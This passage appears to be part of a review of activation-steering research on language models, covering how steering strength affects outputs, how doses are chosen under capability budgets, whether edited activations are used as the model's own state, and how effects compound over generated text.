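Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, derive the effect of the dose mathematically for a much simplified language model. The model stores one vector for each context (the text so far) and turns it into logits with a single matrix, with no layers in between. The vocabulary splits into non-overlapping concepts of equal size, and each context contains tokens from only one concept. A token has one probability after contexts of its own concept and a lower one after all other contexts. They assume the model reproduces the next-token probabilities in its training data exactly. They acknowledge that real contexts mix concepts and that abstract concepts rarely correspond to fixed sets of words.

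The steering vector is the mean of the stored vectors for $q$ contexts with the target concept (the set $P$), minus the mean for $q$ contexts without it (the set $N$). Since the model is linear up to the logits, adding this vector adds a fixed amount to each token's logit for every unit of dose. For a token $w$ that amount is, up to a constant shared by all tokens,

$$L(w) = \frac{1}{q}\sum_{i\in P}\log p(w\mid c_i) - \frac{1}{q}\sum_{i\in N}\log p(w\mid c_i)$$

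which is positive for tokens of the target concept and zero or negative for all others. After softmax, the probability of $w$ in context $c$ at dose $a$ is

$$p_a(w\mid c) = \frac{p(w\mid c)\,e^{a L(w)}}{\sum_u p(u\mid c)\,e^{a L(u)}}$$

In an invented example with three tokens, the context is "The evening was", the target concept is joy, and $L$ is −1 for "quiet", 1 for "pleasant" and 2 for "ecstatic".

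| Dose | "quiet" | "pleasant" | "ecstatic" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 9.0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 51.0% | 37.7% | 11.4% |
| 2 | 9.1% | 49.9% | 41.0% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 30.7% | 68.5% |
| 4 | under 0.1% | 14.1% | 85.8% |

"Pleasant" belongs to the target concept, yet its probability peaks at about 52% near a dose of 1.7 and then falls. The slope of the curve explains why. If $\bar L(a)$ is the average of $L$ under the probabilities at dose $a$, then

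$$\frac{d}{da}\log p_a(w\mid c) = L(w) - \bar L(a)$$

As the dose increases, a token gains probability as long as its $L$ is above the average. The average keeps rising, because probability moves to tokens with high $L$, and it eventually exceeds the $L$ of all but the highest tokens. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that every token's probability rises and then falls, except that tokens with the highest $L$ always gain and those with the lowest always lose. Tokens outside the target concept peak at lower doses than tokens inside it. There may therefore be a useful range of doses where the target words hold most of the probability but it is still spread over several of them.

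The answer margin does not show this bump. In the same formula, the margin of "pleasant" over "quiet" rises by exactly 2 logits per unit of dose, however large the dose. It is still rising at a dose of 4, where the model writes "ecstatic" about six times in seven. A fixed-prompt test that scores only two answers can therefore show steady improvement while most of the probability goes to a third token.

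In the theory, a concept's probability is the sum of its tokens' probabilities. The combined probability of the two joy words rises from 10% to 49%, 91% and 99% as the dose increases from 0 to 3, following the S-shaped curve that Taimeskhanov and colleagues derive for the target concept. If a concept's tokens have neither the highest nor the lowest $L$, its probability falls toward zero as the dose becomes very large in either direction.

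The remaining result concerns cross-entropy, the average negative log probability that a model gives to the actual next tokens of a text. Lower is better. For small doses the increase is

$$\Delta \mathrm{CE}(a) \approx \frac{a^2}{2}\sum_j \pi_j \operatorname{Var}_j(L)$$

where $\pi_j$ is the frequency of context $j$ in the data and $\operatorname{Var}_j(L)$ is the variance of $L$ over the possible next tokens there. There is no term proportional to $a$, because a perfectly trained model is already at the minimum. The gain in the target concept does have such a term. In the invented example, a dose of 0.1 adds 2.1 percentage points to the joy words at a cost of 0.002 in cross-entropy, and a dose of 0.2 adds 4.5 points at a cost of 0.009. Doubling a small dose thus roughly doubles the effect and quadruples the cost. Cross-entropy on ordinary text counts any departure from ordinary text as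 a cost, though, including the joyful wording that the experimenter wanted.

For real transformers, which have many layers and normalise the residual stream between them, Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove only what happens as the dose grows without limit. The added vector eventually dwarfs everything else in the residual stream, so after normalisation the stream is the same for every prompt. The logits then depend only on the steering vector, so cross-entropy levels off.

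### One next token and a long response

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested these predictions on eleven models, from a one-layer network to models with 8 billion parameters. As predicted, cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text rose on both sides of zero and levelled off at large doses. The next-token plots also showed the bump, most clearly for steering at middle and late layers. But each plot follows only the eight tokens that were most probable at a coefficient of 200. For middle layers, all or nearly all of these were words for the target concept, so the plots hardly test whether other tokens peak earlier. At middle layers, the tokens that became most probable at large doses were not generally those with the highest $L$, so the simplified model predicts the shape of the curves there but not which tokens become most probable.

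Each of these plots is for one fixed context, but in a long response the context changes with every token. According to the theory, the dose at which a given word's probability peaks changes too, so a dose that works well for the first word may be too strong by the fiftieth. Small risks per token also add up. If steering gives each token a 0.1% chance of derailing the text, 82% of 200-token responses stay intact, but at 1% per token only 13% do. These two cases would look nearly the same in a plot of the first token's probabilities.

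Taimeskhanov and colleagues point out that a measure based on sampled text can stay flat while the underlying probabilities change. An experimenter who compares fixed prompts with generated text at only one low dose may then conclude that the effect doesn't carry over to generation, when it is just too small to show in the samples at that dose.

They also examined generated text, with 32 completions for each of 12 prompts at every dose. A judge model labelled each completion for whether the target concept was present, and the share of positive labels mostly followed an S-shaped curve. Under the judge's instructions, any word linked to the concept counted, even in a text that made no sense, so the curve could keep rising after the responses had become useless. It could also rise too early. For a small Gemma model steered towards evil, the judge at first counted words such as "cold" and "sad",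 which produced an early rise followed by a dip. Stricter instructions removed most of this effect.

### Curves from generated responses

When a judge rates how well a response expresses a trait, the score usually rises with the steering coefficient and then falls. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, including personality traits, harmful tendencies, writing styles and impersonations of famous people. They added each steering vector at layer 15 with coefficients from 1 to 20, and GPT-4.1 rated the responses for the trait, for coherence and for relevance to the question. Trait scores peaked at low to moderate coefficients, while coherence and relevance fell throughout the range and approached zero at the largest coefficients.

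This inverted U is compatible with the S-shaped curve in the theory. The theory describes the probability of target words at the next position, and a text that only repeated the word "ecstatic" would score perfectly on that measure, but a judge needs sentences to rate how cheerful a personality is. Trait scores may therefore decline mostly because the text becomes incoherent, and a model far past the peak may still assign high probability to the target words.

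The dose at which steering worked best varied by behaviour. A minority of traits, mainly formatting ones, benefited from stronger steering, while impersonations of public figures lost quality at lower doses. The ranking of the behaviours in between is less certain, because two sets of results order them differently. In the dose curves, stock characters such as pirates had some of the highest peaks and personality traits had lower ones. In a separate comparison with prompting, personality traits averaged 90.8 out of 100 under steering and stock characters averaged 67.1.

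Bas and Novak also found, for a vegan persona, that the trait score peaked at a low coefficient when the vector came from few examples, but was still rising at larger coefficients when it came from many. They conclude that more data gives a more stable vector, which is plausible. But they also report that the average difference between the positive and negative activations shrank as the number of examples grew. If the vectors got shorter, the same coefficient changed the activations less, and some of the effect may be due to the vectors' length rather than their stability. Plotting the scores against the relative dose would help separate the two explanations.

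Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, found a similar conflict between effect and quality in a narrower task. The model had to write one question about a given topic, and steering alone determined the type of question, such as one about causes or alternatives. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share of questions of the intended type rose with the coefficient for all seven types, but the score for fluency and format fell at large coefficients. Quality began to fall at smaller coefficients for questions about causes and evidence than for the other types. One dose for all seven types would therefore be too strong for some or too weak for others. Morise's tests on Gemma-2-9B used coefficients from −180 to 300, which he warns are not directly comparable with the Llama coefficients because the normalisation differs.

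### A zero effect that depended on the scale

In Zolfaghari's study, the scale of the dose changed the result. Zolfaghari fine-tuned two versions of each model, one on correct answers and one on plausible wrong ones, and took the difference between their average activations as a direction for dishonesty. Five base models yielded seven runs because one was trained three times with different random seeds. If the direction controls honesty, adding it to the honest version should produce more wrong answers, and subtracting it should produce fewer.

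A pilot used one fixed coefficient for all models, and the effect was exactly zero in two of the seven runs. That result alone could have suggested that the direction does nothing in those models. Zolfaghari then expressed the dose in multiples of each model's average activation length at the chosen layer and tested doses of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, with 60 responses per dose. The table gives the share of wrong answers in four of the runs.

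| Run | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55% | 78% | 53% | 80% | 80% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 58% | 43% | 43% | 60% | 62% |
| Gemma-2-2B (one of three seeds) | 70% | 50% | 47% | 48% | 72% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 50% | 55% | 50% | 48% | 55% |

The exact zeros disappeared, but no run showed a steady rise from −2 to 2. With 60 responses, each percentage has a standard error of about 6.5 points, so many of the differences could be due to chance. In the Gemma-2-2B run, however, wrong answers increased by more than 20 points at both −2 and 2, and the two increases differed by less than 2 points. In six of the seven runs, both −2 and 2 gave more wrong answers than no steering. Both results would be expected if a strong push in either direction simply damaged the model.

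The generated text supports this reading. Zolfaghari inspected five responses per dose and model. At doses of 1 and above in either direction, many responses consisted of one token or short string repeated dozens of times. The automatic scorer compared each response with a correct and an incorrect reference answer, so its results on such strings mean very little. Llama had the largest difference between the two ends, 25 points, and the most broken text. Zolfaghari draws no causal conclusion from the experiment for or against the direction.

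Calibration made doses comparable between models, but the smallest nonzero dose was one full residual length. That could be several times the natural contrast, judging by the figures in *FearCaut-Qwen*, which come from a different model and later layers. The experiment went from a dose that was too weak in at least two runs to doses that broke the text, without testing the range in between. Zolfaghari suggests testing smaller steps between 0 and 1 in future work.

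### Choosing a dose under a capability budget

If the effect and the damage both grow with the dose, researchers need a rule for choosing the dose. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest finding the largest dose before the output clearly degenerates, then searching below it for the dose that gives the strongest effect while keeping the loss of quality within a limit. Raj worked out a similar rule in detail and tested it on four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and hallucination.

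Raj splits the questions for each behaviour into three parts. For sycophancy, Raj uses 900 questions to produce the vector, 300 for selection and 300 for the final test. Raj scales all vectors at a layer to their average length across the seven behaviours, so coefficients are comparable across behaviours. The readout is the probability of the answer that shows the behaviour, calculated as if the two answers were the only options.

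Raj chooses the layer first, based only on behaviour. A quick scan compares coefficients of 1 and −1 at every layer. Raj then tests nine coefficients from −2 to 2 in a window of nine layers around the layer with the largest difference, and chooses the layer with the largest combined gain from its best positive and best negative coefficients.

After choosing the layer, Raj uses three benchmarks to limit the coefficient. They are MMLU (academic knowledge), ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag (everyday common sense). For each coefficient, Raj calculates the change in accuracy and the lower end of its 95% confidence interval. A coefficient is acceptable if this lower end stays within the budget on all three benchmarks, and Raj chooses the acceptable coefficient with the largest behavioural gain. Suppose coefficients of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 raise the behaviour's probability by 0.04, 0.09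 and 0.13, and the worst lower ends are −0.8, −2.1 and −3.8 percentage points. The chosen coefficient is then 0.5 with a budget of 1 point, 1 with a budget of 3 points, and 1.5 with a budget of 5 points. If no coefficient is acceptable, Raj sets it to zero, which leaves the model unsteered.

Raj then freezes the layer and the coefficient and tests them on new questions for both the behaviour and the benchmarks. The choice passes if the behavioural gain is clearly above zero and every benchmark stays within the budget, again judged by the lower end of the interval. Otherwise Raj counts it as a failure and makes no second attempt.

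The behavioural gains persisted at the final test. Across the 109 different nonzero interventions, the mean gain was 0.125 at selection and 0.124 at the test, and the rank correlation between the two sets of gains was 0.945. The benchmark condition was harder to meet.

| Budget | Nonzero doses selected, out of 56 | Survived both tests | Share of nonzero doses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 | 37.5% |
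| 3 points | 55 | 40 | 72.7% |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 | 76.8% |

The 56 cases are the combinations of four models, seven behaviours and two steering directions. The last column leaves out cases where the rule selected a dose of zero, which makes the strictest budget look better than it was in practice. At that budget, only 9 of the 56 cases (16%) ended with a usable nonzero dose. Of the 24 nonzero doses selected, 23 kept their behavioural effect, but 15 failed on a benchmark.

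Some of those failures may not reflect real damage, as Raj acknowledges. Suppose steering changes the result on 5% of 1,500 benchmark questions, half for the better and half for the worse. The true loss is zero, but the 95% interval extends to a loss of about 1.1 points, which exceeds a 1-point budget. The selection rule makes this worse because it tends to pick coefficients that barely passed on the first set of questions, so a little bad luck on the second set can make them fail. Enforcing such a strict budget requires more benchmark questions.

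The budget limits the decline only on the tasks it covers. At the 3-point setting, accuracy fell by an average of 10.2 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems not used in the selection. That figure is uncertain, because the test had only 64 problems and only 14 of the 56 cases showed a clear decline. A much larger test on encyclopedia text showed the role of the dose more clearly. Next-token prediction loss increased with the relative dose, with a rank correlation of 0.819, as the theory predicts for cross-entropy.

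Raj's rule also picks the layer before taking damage into account, so it could miss a layer with a slightly weaker effect but a better compromise between effect and damage. Its behavioural score comes from two-option questions, and a later section examines how the frozen doses worked in open-ended generation.

### One dose, the best dose or the whole curve

A result at a single dose supports a claim about that dose. If the researcher fixed the dose in advance, as Gao and colleagues did, no search over doses can inflate the estimate. But a negative result at a single dose can't show whether the direction has no effect or the push was too small to reveal one. The zeros in Zolfaghari's pilot were compatible with both explanations.

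Reporting the best of several doses requires fresh data. Suppose a vector has no effect at any of 20 doses, and each measured rate has a standard error of 6.5 points. The best-looking dose will show a gain of about 12 points on average, by chance alone. The inflation can be smaller, as in Raj's experiment, where the gain hardly shrank on new questions, probably because there were only four nonzero coefficients in each direction and the readout was a precise probability instead of a yes-or-no rating. Generated responses are noisier and more expensive, so skipping the test on fresh data is riskier in studies of generation. For Gemma, Morise reports the best score for each question type over 17 coefficients and two versions of the vector, among settings with a sufficiently high format score. The comparison between methods may well be fair, but a new set of topics would give a better estimate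 of the chosen coefficient's effect.

A full curve of effect against dose is the most informative. It shows whether the effect grows steadily, where it reverses and where the text breaks down, provided the researcher also plots text quality. Two doses on opposite sides of a peak can give the same score, one from fluent responses and the other from damaged ones, and a reader can't tell them apart without the curve. The curve should include negative doses, because a change in the same direction at both ends, as in Zolfaghari's runs, points to general damage. It should also include small steps near zero, where in theory the effect is largest relative to the loss of text quality.

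For others to reproduce the curve, the report has to give the coefficient, the length of the vector, the average length of the residual stream, and the layer and token positions where the vector is added. Readers can then calculate the relative dose or convert it to another unit. Researchers should also measure the fixed-prompt effect and the generative effect at the same set of doses. In the simplified model, the answer margin grows without limit as the dose increases, while the trait scores in Bas and Novak peak and then decline. A comparison at a single dose could therefore show agreement, disagreement or a reversed sign, depending on the dose chosen.

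## Testing whether the model uses the edited activation as its own state

A dose curve shows how much an intervention changes the output, but not what the added vector does in the layers between the intervention and the logits. Researchers may take a successful intervention to support any of three claims. The weakest is that it changes the output. A stronger claim is that the effect depends on the vector's direction as well as its length. The strongest is that the model uses the edited value as it would use a value it had computed itself.

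Suppose a model is adding up a bill, and an experimenter changes its internal running total from 40 to 50. If the model computes with the new total, it should answer 57 when the next item costs 7 and 59 when it costs 9. An edit that only makes "57" a more likely answer would pass the first test but fail the second. The difference matters for generated text because a changed running total predictably affects every later step.

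### Editing a running state

Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) ran this kind of test on a puzzle in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* The prompt gives a starting state and a list of moves, and the model reports the final state. Each state has a visible part, which takes one of four values, and a hidden bit. The visible part depends only on which moves occur, but the hidden bit also depends on their order, so the model has to follow the moves one at a time. The puzzle's two versions take their rules from the quaternion group (Q8) and the dihedral group (D8), the two eight-element groups in which the order of multiplication matters. Shih and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to write the state after every move before giving its final answer.

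They edited the residual stream at the token where the current hidden bit stands. For each state $s$ they had computed the average activation $\mu(s)$ at that token in layer 12. With $\tilde s$ for the state that has the same visible part and the opposite hidden bit, the edit is

$$h \leftarrow h + \Pi\,\big[\mu(\tilde s) - \mu(s)\big]$$

where $\Pi$ keeps only the part of the difference inside a 16-dimensional subspace. The text itself stays as it was, so the page may show a 1 while the internal value now stands for 0.

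On held-out items, the model's next hidden bit matched the result of applying the next move to the edited state in 80% of cases in Q8 and 91% in D8. Edits of the same rank in a random subspace, or in one orthogonal to the chosen subspace, produced a match in about 2% of cases. A model unaffected by the edit should score near zero here, because the original and edited states lead to opposite next bits. The edit worked only in the model trained to write out its states. The pretrained model and a version fine-tuned only on final answers stayed at chance.

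High agreement could still mean the edit pushes the model towards a particular answer. The move-swap control tests for this by changing the next move while keeping the edited state the same. Suppose the trace shows a 1, the edit sets the internal value to 0, and the next move can either keep the bit or flip it.

| What the model does | Next bit if the move keeps it | Next bit if the move flips it |
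|---|---|---|
| Ignores the edit and continues from 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Continues from the edited value 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Writes 0 because the edit favours that answer | 0 | 0 |

The last two rows look the same if only the move that keeps the bit is used. The score is the share of predictions that fit the actual move minus the share that fit the alternative move, so a model whose predictions didn't depend on the move would score zero. The score was 0.57 in Q8 and 0.68 in D8.

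The inserted activation might also already contain the next step, so that the model would only have to copy it. To test this, Shih and colleagues took the activation from a single real occurrence of the desired state, in a sequence that continued with the opposite bit. The model followed the move in its own prompt on 80% of items in Q8 and 90% in D8. On the rest, it followed the continuation from the other sequence. In Mistral-7B, trained the same way, agreement with the edited state was 93% and 94%, and scores on both controls were between 0.84 and 0.89.

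They also traced how later layers read the edited value through attention, which transformers use to pass information between token positions. In Q8, cutting a single attention connection in layer 22 removed 94% of the model's preference for the edited state over the original one. In D8, no single connection accounted for more than 24%, while four together accounted for 69%. A value can therefore be stored compactly and still reach the output by several routes.

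### The same edit in traces the model wrote

In all of these tests, the experimenters supplied the correct trace up to the edited token. In a further test, the model wrote its own trace with greedy decoding, and the experimenters edited a bit it had produced. They scored only traces correct up to that point, which were 46% of traces in Q8 and 77% in D8.

| | Q8 | D8 |
|---|---|---|
| Next bit follows the edited state, supplied trace | 80% | 91% |
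| Next bit follows the edited state, model's own trace | 66% | 90% |
| Final answer follows the edited state, model's own trace | 72% | 85% |
| Move-swap score, supplied trace | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| Move-swap score, model's own trace | 0.26 | 0.64 |

Shih and colleagues had set 70% as the threshold for success at the next step, and Q8 fell short of it. The edit still persisted through later steps in both puzzles without further intervention. These figures don't cover traces that had already gone wrong before the edit, which were more than half of the traces in Q8. The result is good evidence that an internal edit can redirect a long computation when training has given the model a clear state to edit.

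### Steering with a vector far larger than the natural change

Most steering experiments involve no explicit state with a known update rule. Shih and colleagues examined one common method, function vectors, which Todd and colleagues introduced in 2024. To make a function vector, the experimenter takes a few attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer, and averages their outputs over prompts that demonstrate a task. The experimenter then adds the result to the residual stream.

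They first tried this in the Q8 puzzle. The function vector produced the desired next state on 64% of held-out examples, compared with 80% for the state edit. But its change to the residual stream was about 2.2 times as long as the state edit's, and the cosine similarity between the two changes was 0.25. Only 6% to 13% of the squared length of the function vector's change lay in the subspace that held the state. The function vector therefore did not write the state directly, though later layers might still turn its change into the same state.

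The main comparison used ordinary word tasks. A prompt with ten correct examples, such as dog → perro and cat → gato, leads the model to translate the next word. A shuffled prompt reassigns the answers among the same words, as in dog → gato. Steering is meant to restore the correct answer on the shuffled prompt. If it does so by recreating the activation that the correct prompt produces, then copying that activation into the shuffled run should also restore the answer, and so should the steering vector when scaled to the length of the natural difference between the two runs' activations.

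Shih and colleagues measured the change in the answer margin. As a reference, they replaced the activation at the last prompt token with the one from the correct prompt, at the chosen layer and every later layer. This produced the right answer on all 64 test prompts and raised the margin by 4.41 in log probability in Qwen2.5-7B and by 2.64 in Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives every other effect as a fraction of that gain.

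| Intervention on the shuffled prompt | Qwen, present to past tense | Llama, English to Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Function vector at its working strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Correct-prompt activation at one layer | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Function vector at natural length | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Natural difference, stretched to the function vector's length | 0.612 | −0.101 |
| Function vector for another task, same length | 0.665 | −0.028 |
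| Random direction, same length | 0.175 | −0.316 |

The working vector was 77 times as long as the median natural change in Qwen (210.8 versus 2.74) and 26 times as long in Llama (20.2 versus 0.78). The relative dose instead compares the vector's length with that of the whole residual stream. In Qwen, the effect at natural length is almost exactly 1/77 of the full effect, as it would be if the effect grew in proportion to the vector's length. In Llama, it is about half of the 1/26 that proportional growth would give.

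Both predictions therefore failed, which limits what a researcher can claim about the model's normal mechanism. Finding a vector that makes a model translate into Spanish does not show that the model represents the translation task by moving its activations along that vector. In Llama, the natural change at that layer was far too small to cause this. Copying the model's own activation from a successful translation into that layer alone also had no effect, so the vector that worked produced the same answer in some other way.

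Steering did, however, succeed as a means of control. One addition at one layer produced 54% and 82% of the gain from replacing activations through all the remaining layers. A user who wants translations may not care whether the model produced them in its usual way. But knowing how the model usually translates does little to predict what else such a large edit will change, so researchers have to measure the side effects.

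### Whether the direction matters

The lower rows of the table test whether the effect is specific to this vector's direction, and the results differ between the two models. In Llama, none of the four other directions came close to the function vector's effect at the same length. In Qwen, the vector for another task worked at least as well, as did the natural difference stretched to 77 times its length, while a random direction was much weaker. A researcher who had run only a norm-matched random control in Qwen would have seen 0.54 for the function vector against 0.18 for the random one, and probably reported a specific effect. Vectors for other tasks are a stricter control, and they take little extra work if the study already covers several tasks.

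Two follow-up tests covered more tasks. In one, Shih and colleagues added the vector at its usual layer and subtracted it at a later one. If the model had quickly converted the added vector into a task state of its own, the effect should have remained after the subtraction. In all 14 cases it disappeared unless the subtraction came late in the network, from about layer 22 in Qwen and layer 18 in Llama. In the other test, they assigned the correct answer to one of two arbitrary labels and then swapped the labels. The unsteered models followed the swap on 93% of pairs in Qwen and 70% in Llama, but the effect of steering did not reverse with it, so the vector was not supplying an abstract signal for "the correct answer". Gao and colleagues' relettering had shown a similar dependence on particular tokens.

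Neither test explains how the large vector works. The evidence also covers only one task and one layer per model in the main comparison, and Shih and colleagues chose both because steering was effective there. It is still unknown how often steering depends on such large vectors. The comparison with the state edit is also uneven, because that experiment used a model trained to have an editable state.

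One possible reason why small edits fade comes from *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026), which proposes that successive layers pull a disturbed activation back towards natural ones, so steering works only if it moves the activation into a different basin. This is a hypothesis, and the roughly proportional effect in Qwen shows no sign of such a threshold. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compares steering in a straight line with steering along a curved surface fitted to natural activations, on questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. The curved path gave outputs closer to those of the unsteered model, so some of the unnaturalness may come from steering in a straight line.

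*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that, under practical assumptions, a steered activation almost surely matches no activation that any prompt could produce. Prompts form a countable set, so they reach only countably many points in a continuous space, and even a tiny push will nearly always miss them all. The proof therefore rules out an exact match but does not measure the distance to the nearest natural activation. Shih and colleagues' length ratios are more informative about that distance, although they describe only the size of the push at one layer.

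### Different vectors with the same effect

Even a vector of modest length need not be the model's own representation of a behaviour. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that behaviour alone can't single out one vector. For small doses, the change in the logits is approximately linear:

$$z(a) \approx z(0) + a\,J\,v$$

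Here $J$ is the Jacobian, the matrix that states how much each logit changes per unit of change in each entry of the activation. If some direction $v_0$ has no effect on any logit, then $Jv_0 = 0$ and

$$J(v + v_0) = Jv + Jv_0 = Jv$$

so $v$ and $v + v_0$ produce the same output. Any multiple of $v_0$ would do as well, which gives infinitely many equivalent vectors. As a toy case, take an activation with three entries, where the logits depend only on the first two. The vectors (1, 2, 0) and (1, 2, 5) then have identical effects, although their cosine similarity is only 0.41. A researcher who found the second vector might interpret the 5 as part of the concept.

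The algebra is correct, but it applies only if some directions have no effect on the logits. The proof also assumes that the Jacobian's null space (the set of these directions) is the same for every prompt, although the Jacobian changes from prompt to prompt. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimated the size of this space from how the activations vary, and found only 57 to 63 important dimensions out of 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Directions in which activations rarely vary may still affect the logits, and Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they did not verify the connection between low variance and having no effect on the logits.

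One set of experiments steered Llama and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct towards five traits, including formality and politeness, then added a random vector at right angles to the steering vector. Classifier scores for texts generated with and without the random vector differed by an average of 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen. Effects below 0.2 are usually considered negligible. This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because the added vectors had length 1 and the result may show only that a small addition has little effect.

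When the added vector was as long as the steering vector, Venkatesh and Kurapath compared logits instead. The perpendicular vector moved the logits 85% to 105% as much as steering had in Qwen, and 54% to 84% as much in Llama, so the models clearly did not ignore it. Venkatesh and Kurapath note that this change was smaller than the gap between the steering vector and a random vector of equal length. However, two perpendicular vectors of equal length are $\sqrt{2}$ times that length apart, which by itself would make the ratio of the change to the gap about 0.71. The ratios in Qwen were 0.67 to 0.73.

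Venkatesh and Kurapath's other comparison is closer to what researchers do in practice. They built one vector from average differences, as in CAA, and another from the direction in which the activations varied most. The cosine similarities between the two ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet the scores of the resulting texts never differed by more than about a quarter of a standard deviation. This agreement is convincing only where each vector clearly changes the trait by itself, because two vectors with little effect would also produce similar texts. They report that steering reliably shifted behaviour, and they see the problem as one of interpretation, not effectiveness.

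Two editing methods can also work equally well because they share an effective component. In *Prior Directions*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied models that handle images and text. A sentence in the prompt gave an outdated location for an item on a screenshot, and the models often chose that location even though the image showed the item elsewhere. The researchers recorded how the sentence changed the activations, fitted a subspace to those changes, and subtracted part of the change within it, which corrected 60 of 66 errors. They then fitted another subspace after shuffling which activations belonged together. This second subspace captured less of the change in new examples, but using it still corrected 59 of the 66 errors.

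The near tie occurred because most of the shuffled version's edit on each example pointed along the original subspace. That part alone also corrected 59 errors, while the perpendicular remainder, scaled to the same length, corrected 20. A researcher with two successful vectors that look different can run the same test by splitting one into a part along the other and a part at right angles to it, then testing each part at equal length. If only the shared part works, the two vectors are less different than their cosine similarity suggests.

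### What a failed edit shows

Negative results are harder to interpret. Suppose a model keeps the same running bit at two token positions, and later layers use the second copy whenever the two disagree. Editing the first copy would change nothing, even though the model relies on that bit at every step. Shih and colleagues' one-layer replacement has this limit because it changed only the last prompt token and left the shuffled examples in place at all earlier positions. The task information could have been at those earlier positions, spread over several activations, or not yet computed.

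*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) turns this into a rule for evidence. A positive result must exceed the result of a control that removes the variable's identity and keeps as much else as possible the same. The edits must also be of comparable size. A negative result supports only a verdict of "not established" for the site, readout and strength tested, because the variable could act through another subspace, a nonlinear encoding or untested components.

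The rule comes from a study of how models explain their answers. Adding a sentence to the prompt saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option raised the rate of that answer by 64 to 68 percentage points in three models. The models' explanations rarely mentioned the expert. Eftekharizadeh asked whether the computation behind the explanation nevertheless used the cue, and looked for a direction in the residual stream that represented which option the expert had named. Such a direction was easy to find, with an $R^2$ of 0.94 to 0.97 on new items, where 1 is perfect prediction.

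Erasing the fitted direction had little effect on the explanation's next-token probabilities. The largest effect, in Llama-3.2-3B, was 0.28% of the effect of changing the cue itself. It was clearly larger than the effect of erasing a random direction with the same statistics as the activations, which on its own would have suggested that the effect was specific to the fitted direction. But a direction fitted by the same procedure to scrambled labels reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect, with edits of similar size.

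A fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, did pass when Eftekharizadeh replaced the component along the direction instead of erasing it. However, those edits were about three times as large as the scrambled control's and twelve times as large as the random control's. All the directions had length 1, but the size of a replacement depends on the difference between the old and new values along the direction. Researchers who erase or replace components therefore need to report the size of the change as well as the length of the vector.

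Despite these results, the explanations may still depend on the cue. The edits changed one direction at one position, and Eftekharizadeh chose the layer where the cue was easiest to decode, which may not be where the model uses it. The generated text did not resolve the question either. In one run on Llama-3.2-3B, 1,987 of 2,010 comparisons of greedy explanations showed an effect of exactly zero, because the edits rarely changed which token had the highest logit.

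## What changes when the model writes its own text

Once an intervention has changed one generated token, the model predicts every later token from a different text, so it could continue differently even if the experimenter switched the intervention off.

### Direct and text-carried effects

Suppose a steered model is giving its opinion of a user's short story and has reached the fortieth token. Two things can now differ from the unsteered run. The steering vector is changing the activations, and the first 39 tokens may be different words. Let $f_t(a, c)$ be a readout at step $t$ with dose $a$ and preceding text $c$, such as the probability that the next sentence contains praise. If $c_0$ is the text from the unsteered run and $c_a$ the text from the steered run, the total change splits into two parts:

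$$f_t(a,c_a)-f_t(0,c_0)=\underbrace{f_t(a,c_0)-f_t(0,c_0)}_{\text{direct}}+\underbrace{f_t(a,c_a)-f_t(a,c_0)}_{\text{text-carried}}$$

The direct effect is the change steering causes when the preceding text is held fixed. Steering also changes the text the model writes, and the text-carried effect is the change this different text causes when the dose is held fixed. Sampled text varies from run to run, so each effect is an average. The table gives invented values for the probability of praise.

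| | Text from the unsteered run | Text from the steered run |
|---|---|---|
| Steering off | 10% | 60% |
| Steering on | 20% | 80% |

The total change is 70 percentage points, of which 10 are direct and 60 text-carried. A researcher could equally change the text first and then the dose, which gives 50 points for the text and 20 for steering. The results differ because steering has a larger effect in this example once the text contains praise. Reporting all four cells avoids choosing between the two splits. The researcher fills the two mixed cells by prefilling, which means placing ready-made text at the start of the model's response and letting the model continue from there.

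The formula doesn't explicitly show that each new token also depends, through attention, on activations the model computed at earlier positions. If steering was on at those positions, the stored activations differ from those in an unsteered run even where the words are the same. We count this as part of the direct effect because it doesn't depend on a change in the text.

A fixed-prompt test measures the intervention's effect at the first step of the answer, before the model has written anything. The text-carried term is therefore zero, and the test captures only the direct effect at that step. Teacher forcing covers more steps, but it uses the same reference answer with and without the intervention, so the text-carried term is zero at each of them too. In the invented example, even a perfect measurement of the direct effect would miss most of the change.

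### Small error rates over many tokens

Let $q_j$ be the probability that token $j$ of an answer is right, given that all the earlier ones are. The probability that all $K$ tokens are right is the product

$$P(\text{all right}) = \prod_{j=1}^{K} q_j$$

If every $q_j$ is 0.96 on every question, a 10-token answer is entirely correct 66% of the time and a 50-token answer 13% of the time. This calculation assumes that errors are independent, which real errors are not.

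Errors tend to cluster in the answers to certain questions. Suppose 96% of tokens are right across many 10-token answers, an average of 0.4 wrong tokens per answer. If the wrong tokens all fall in answers that are wrong from start to finish, 96% of the answers are fully right, but if no answer has more than one wrong token, only 60% are. The token average alone can't distinguish between these cases.

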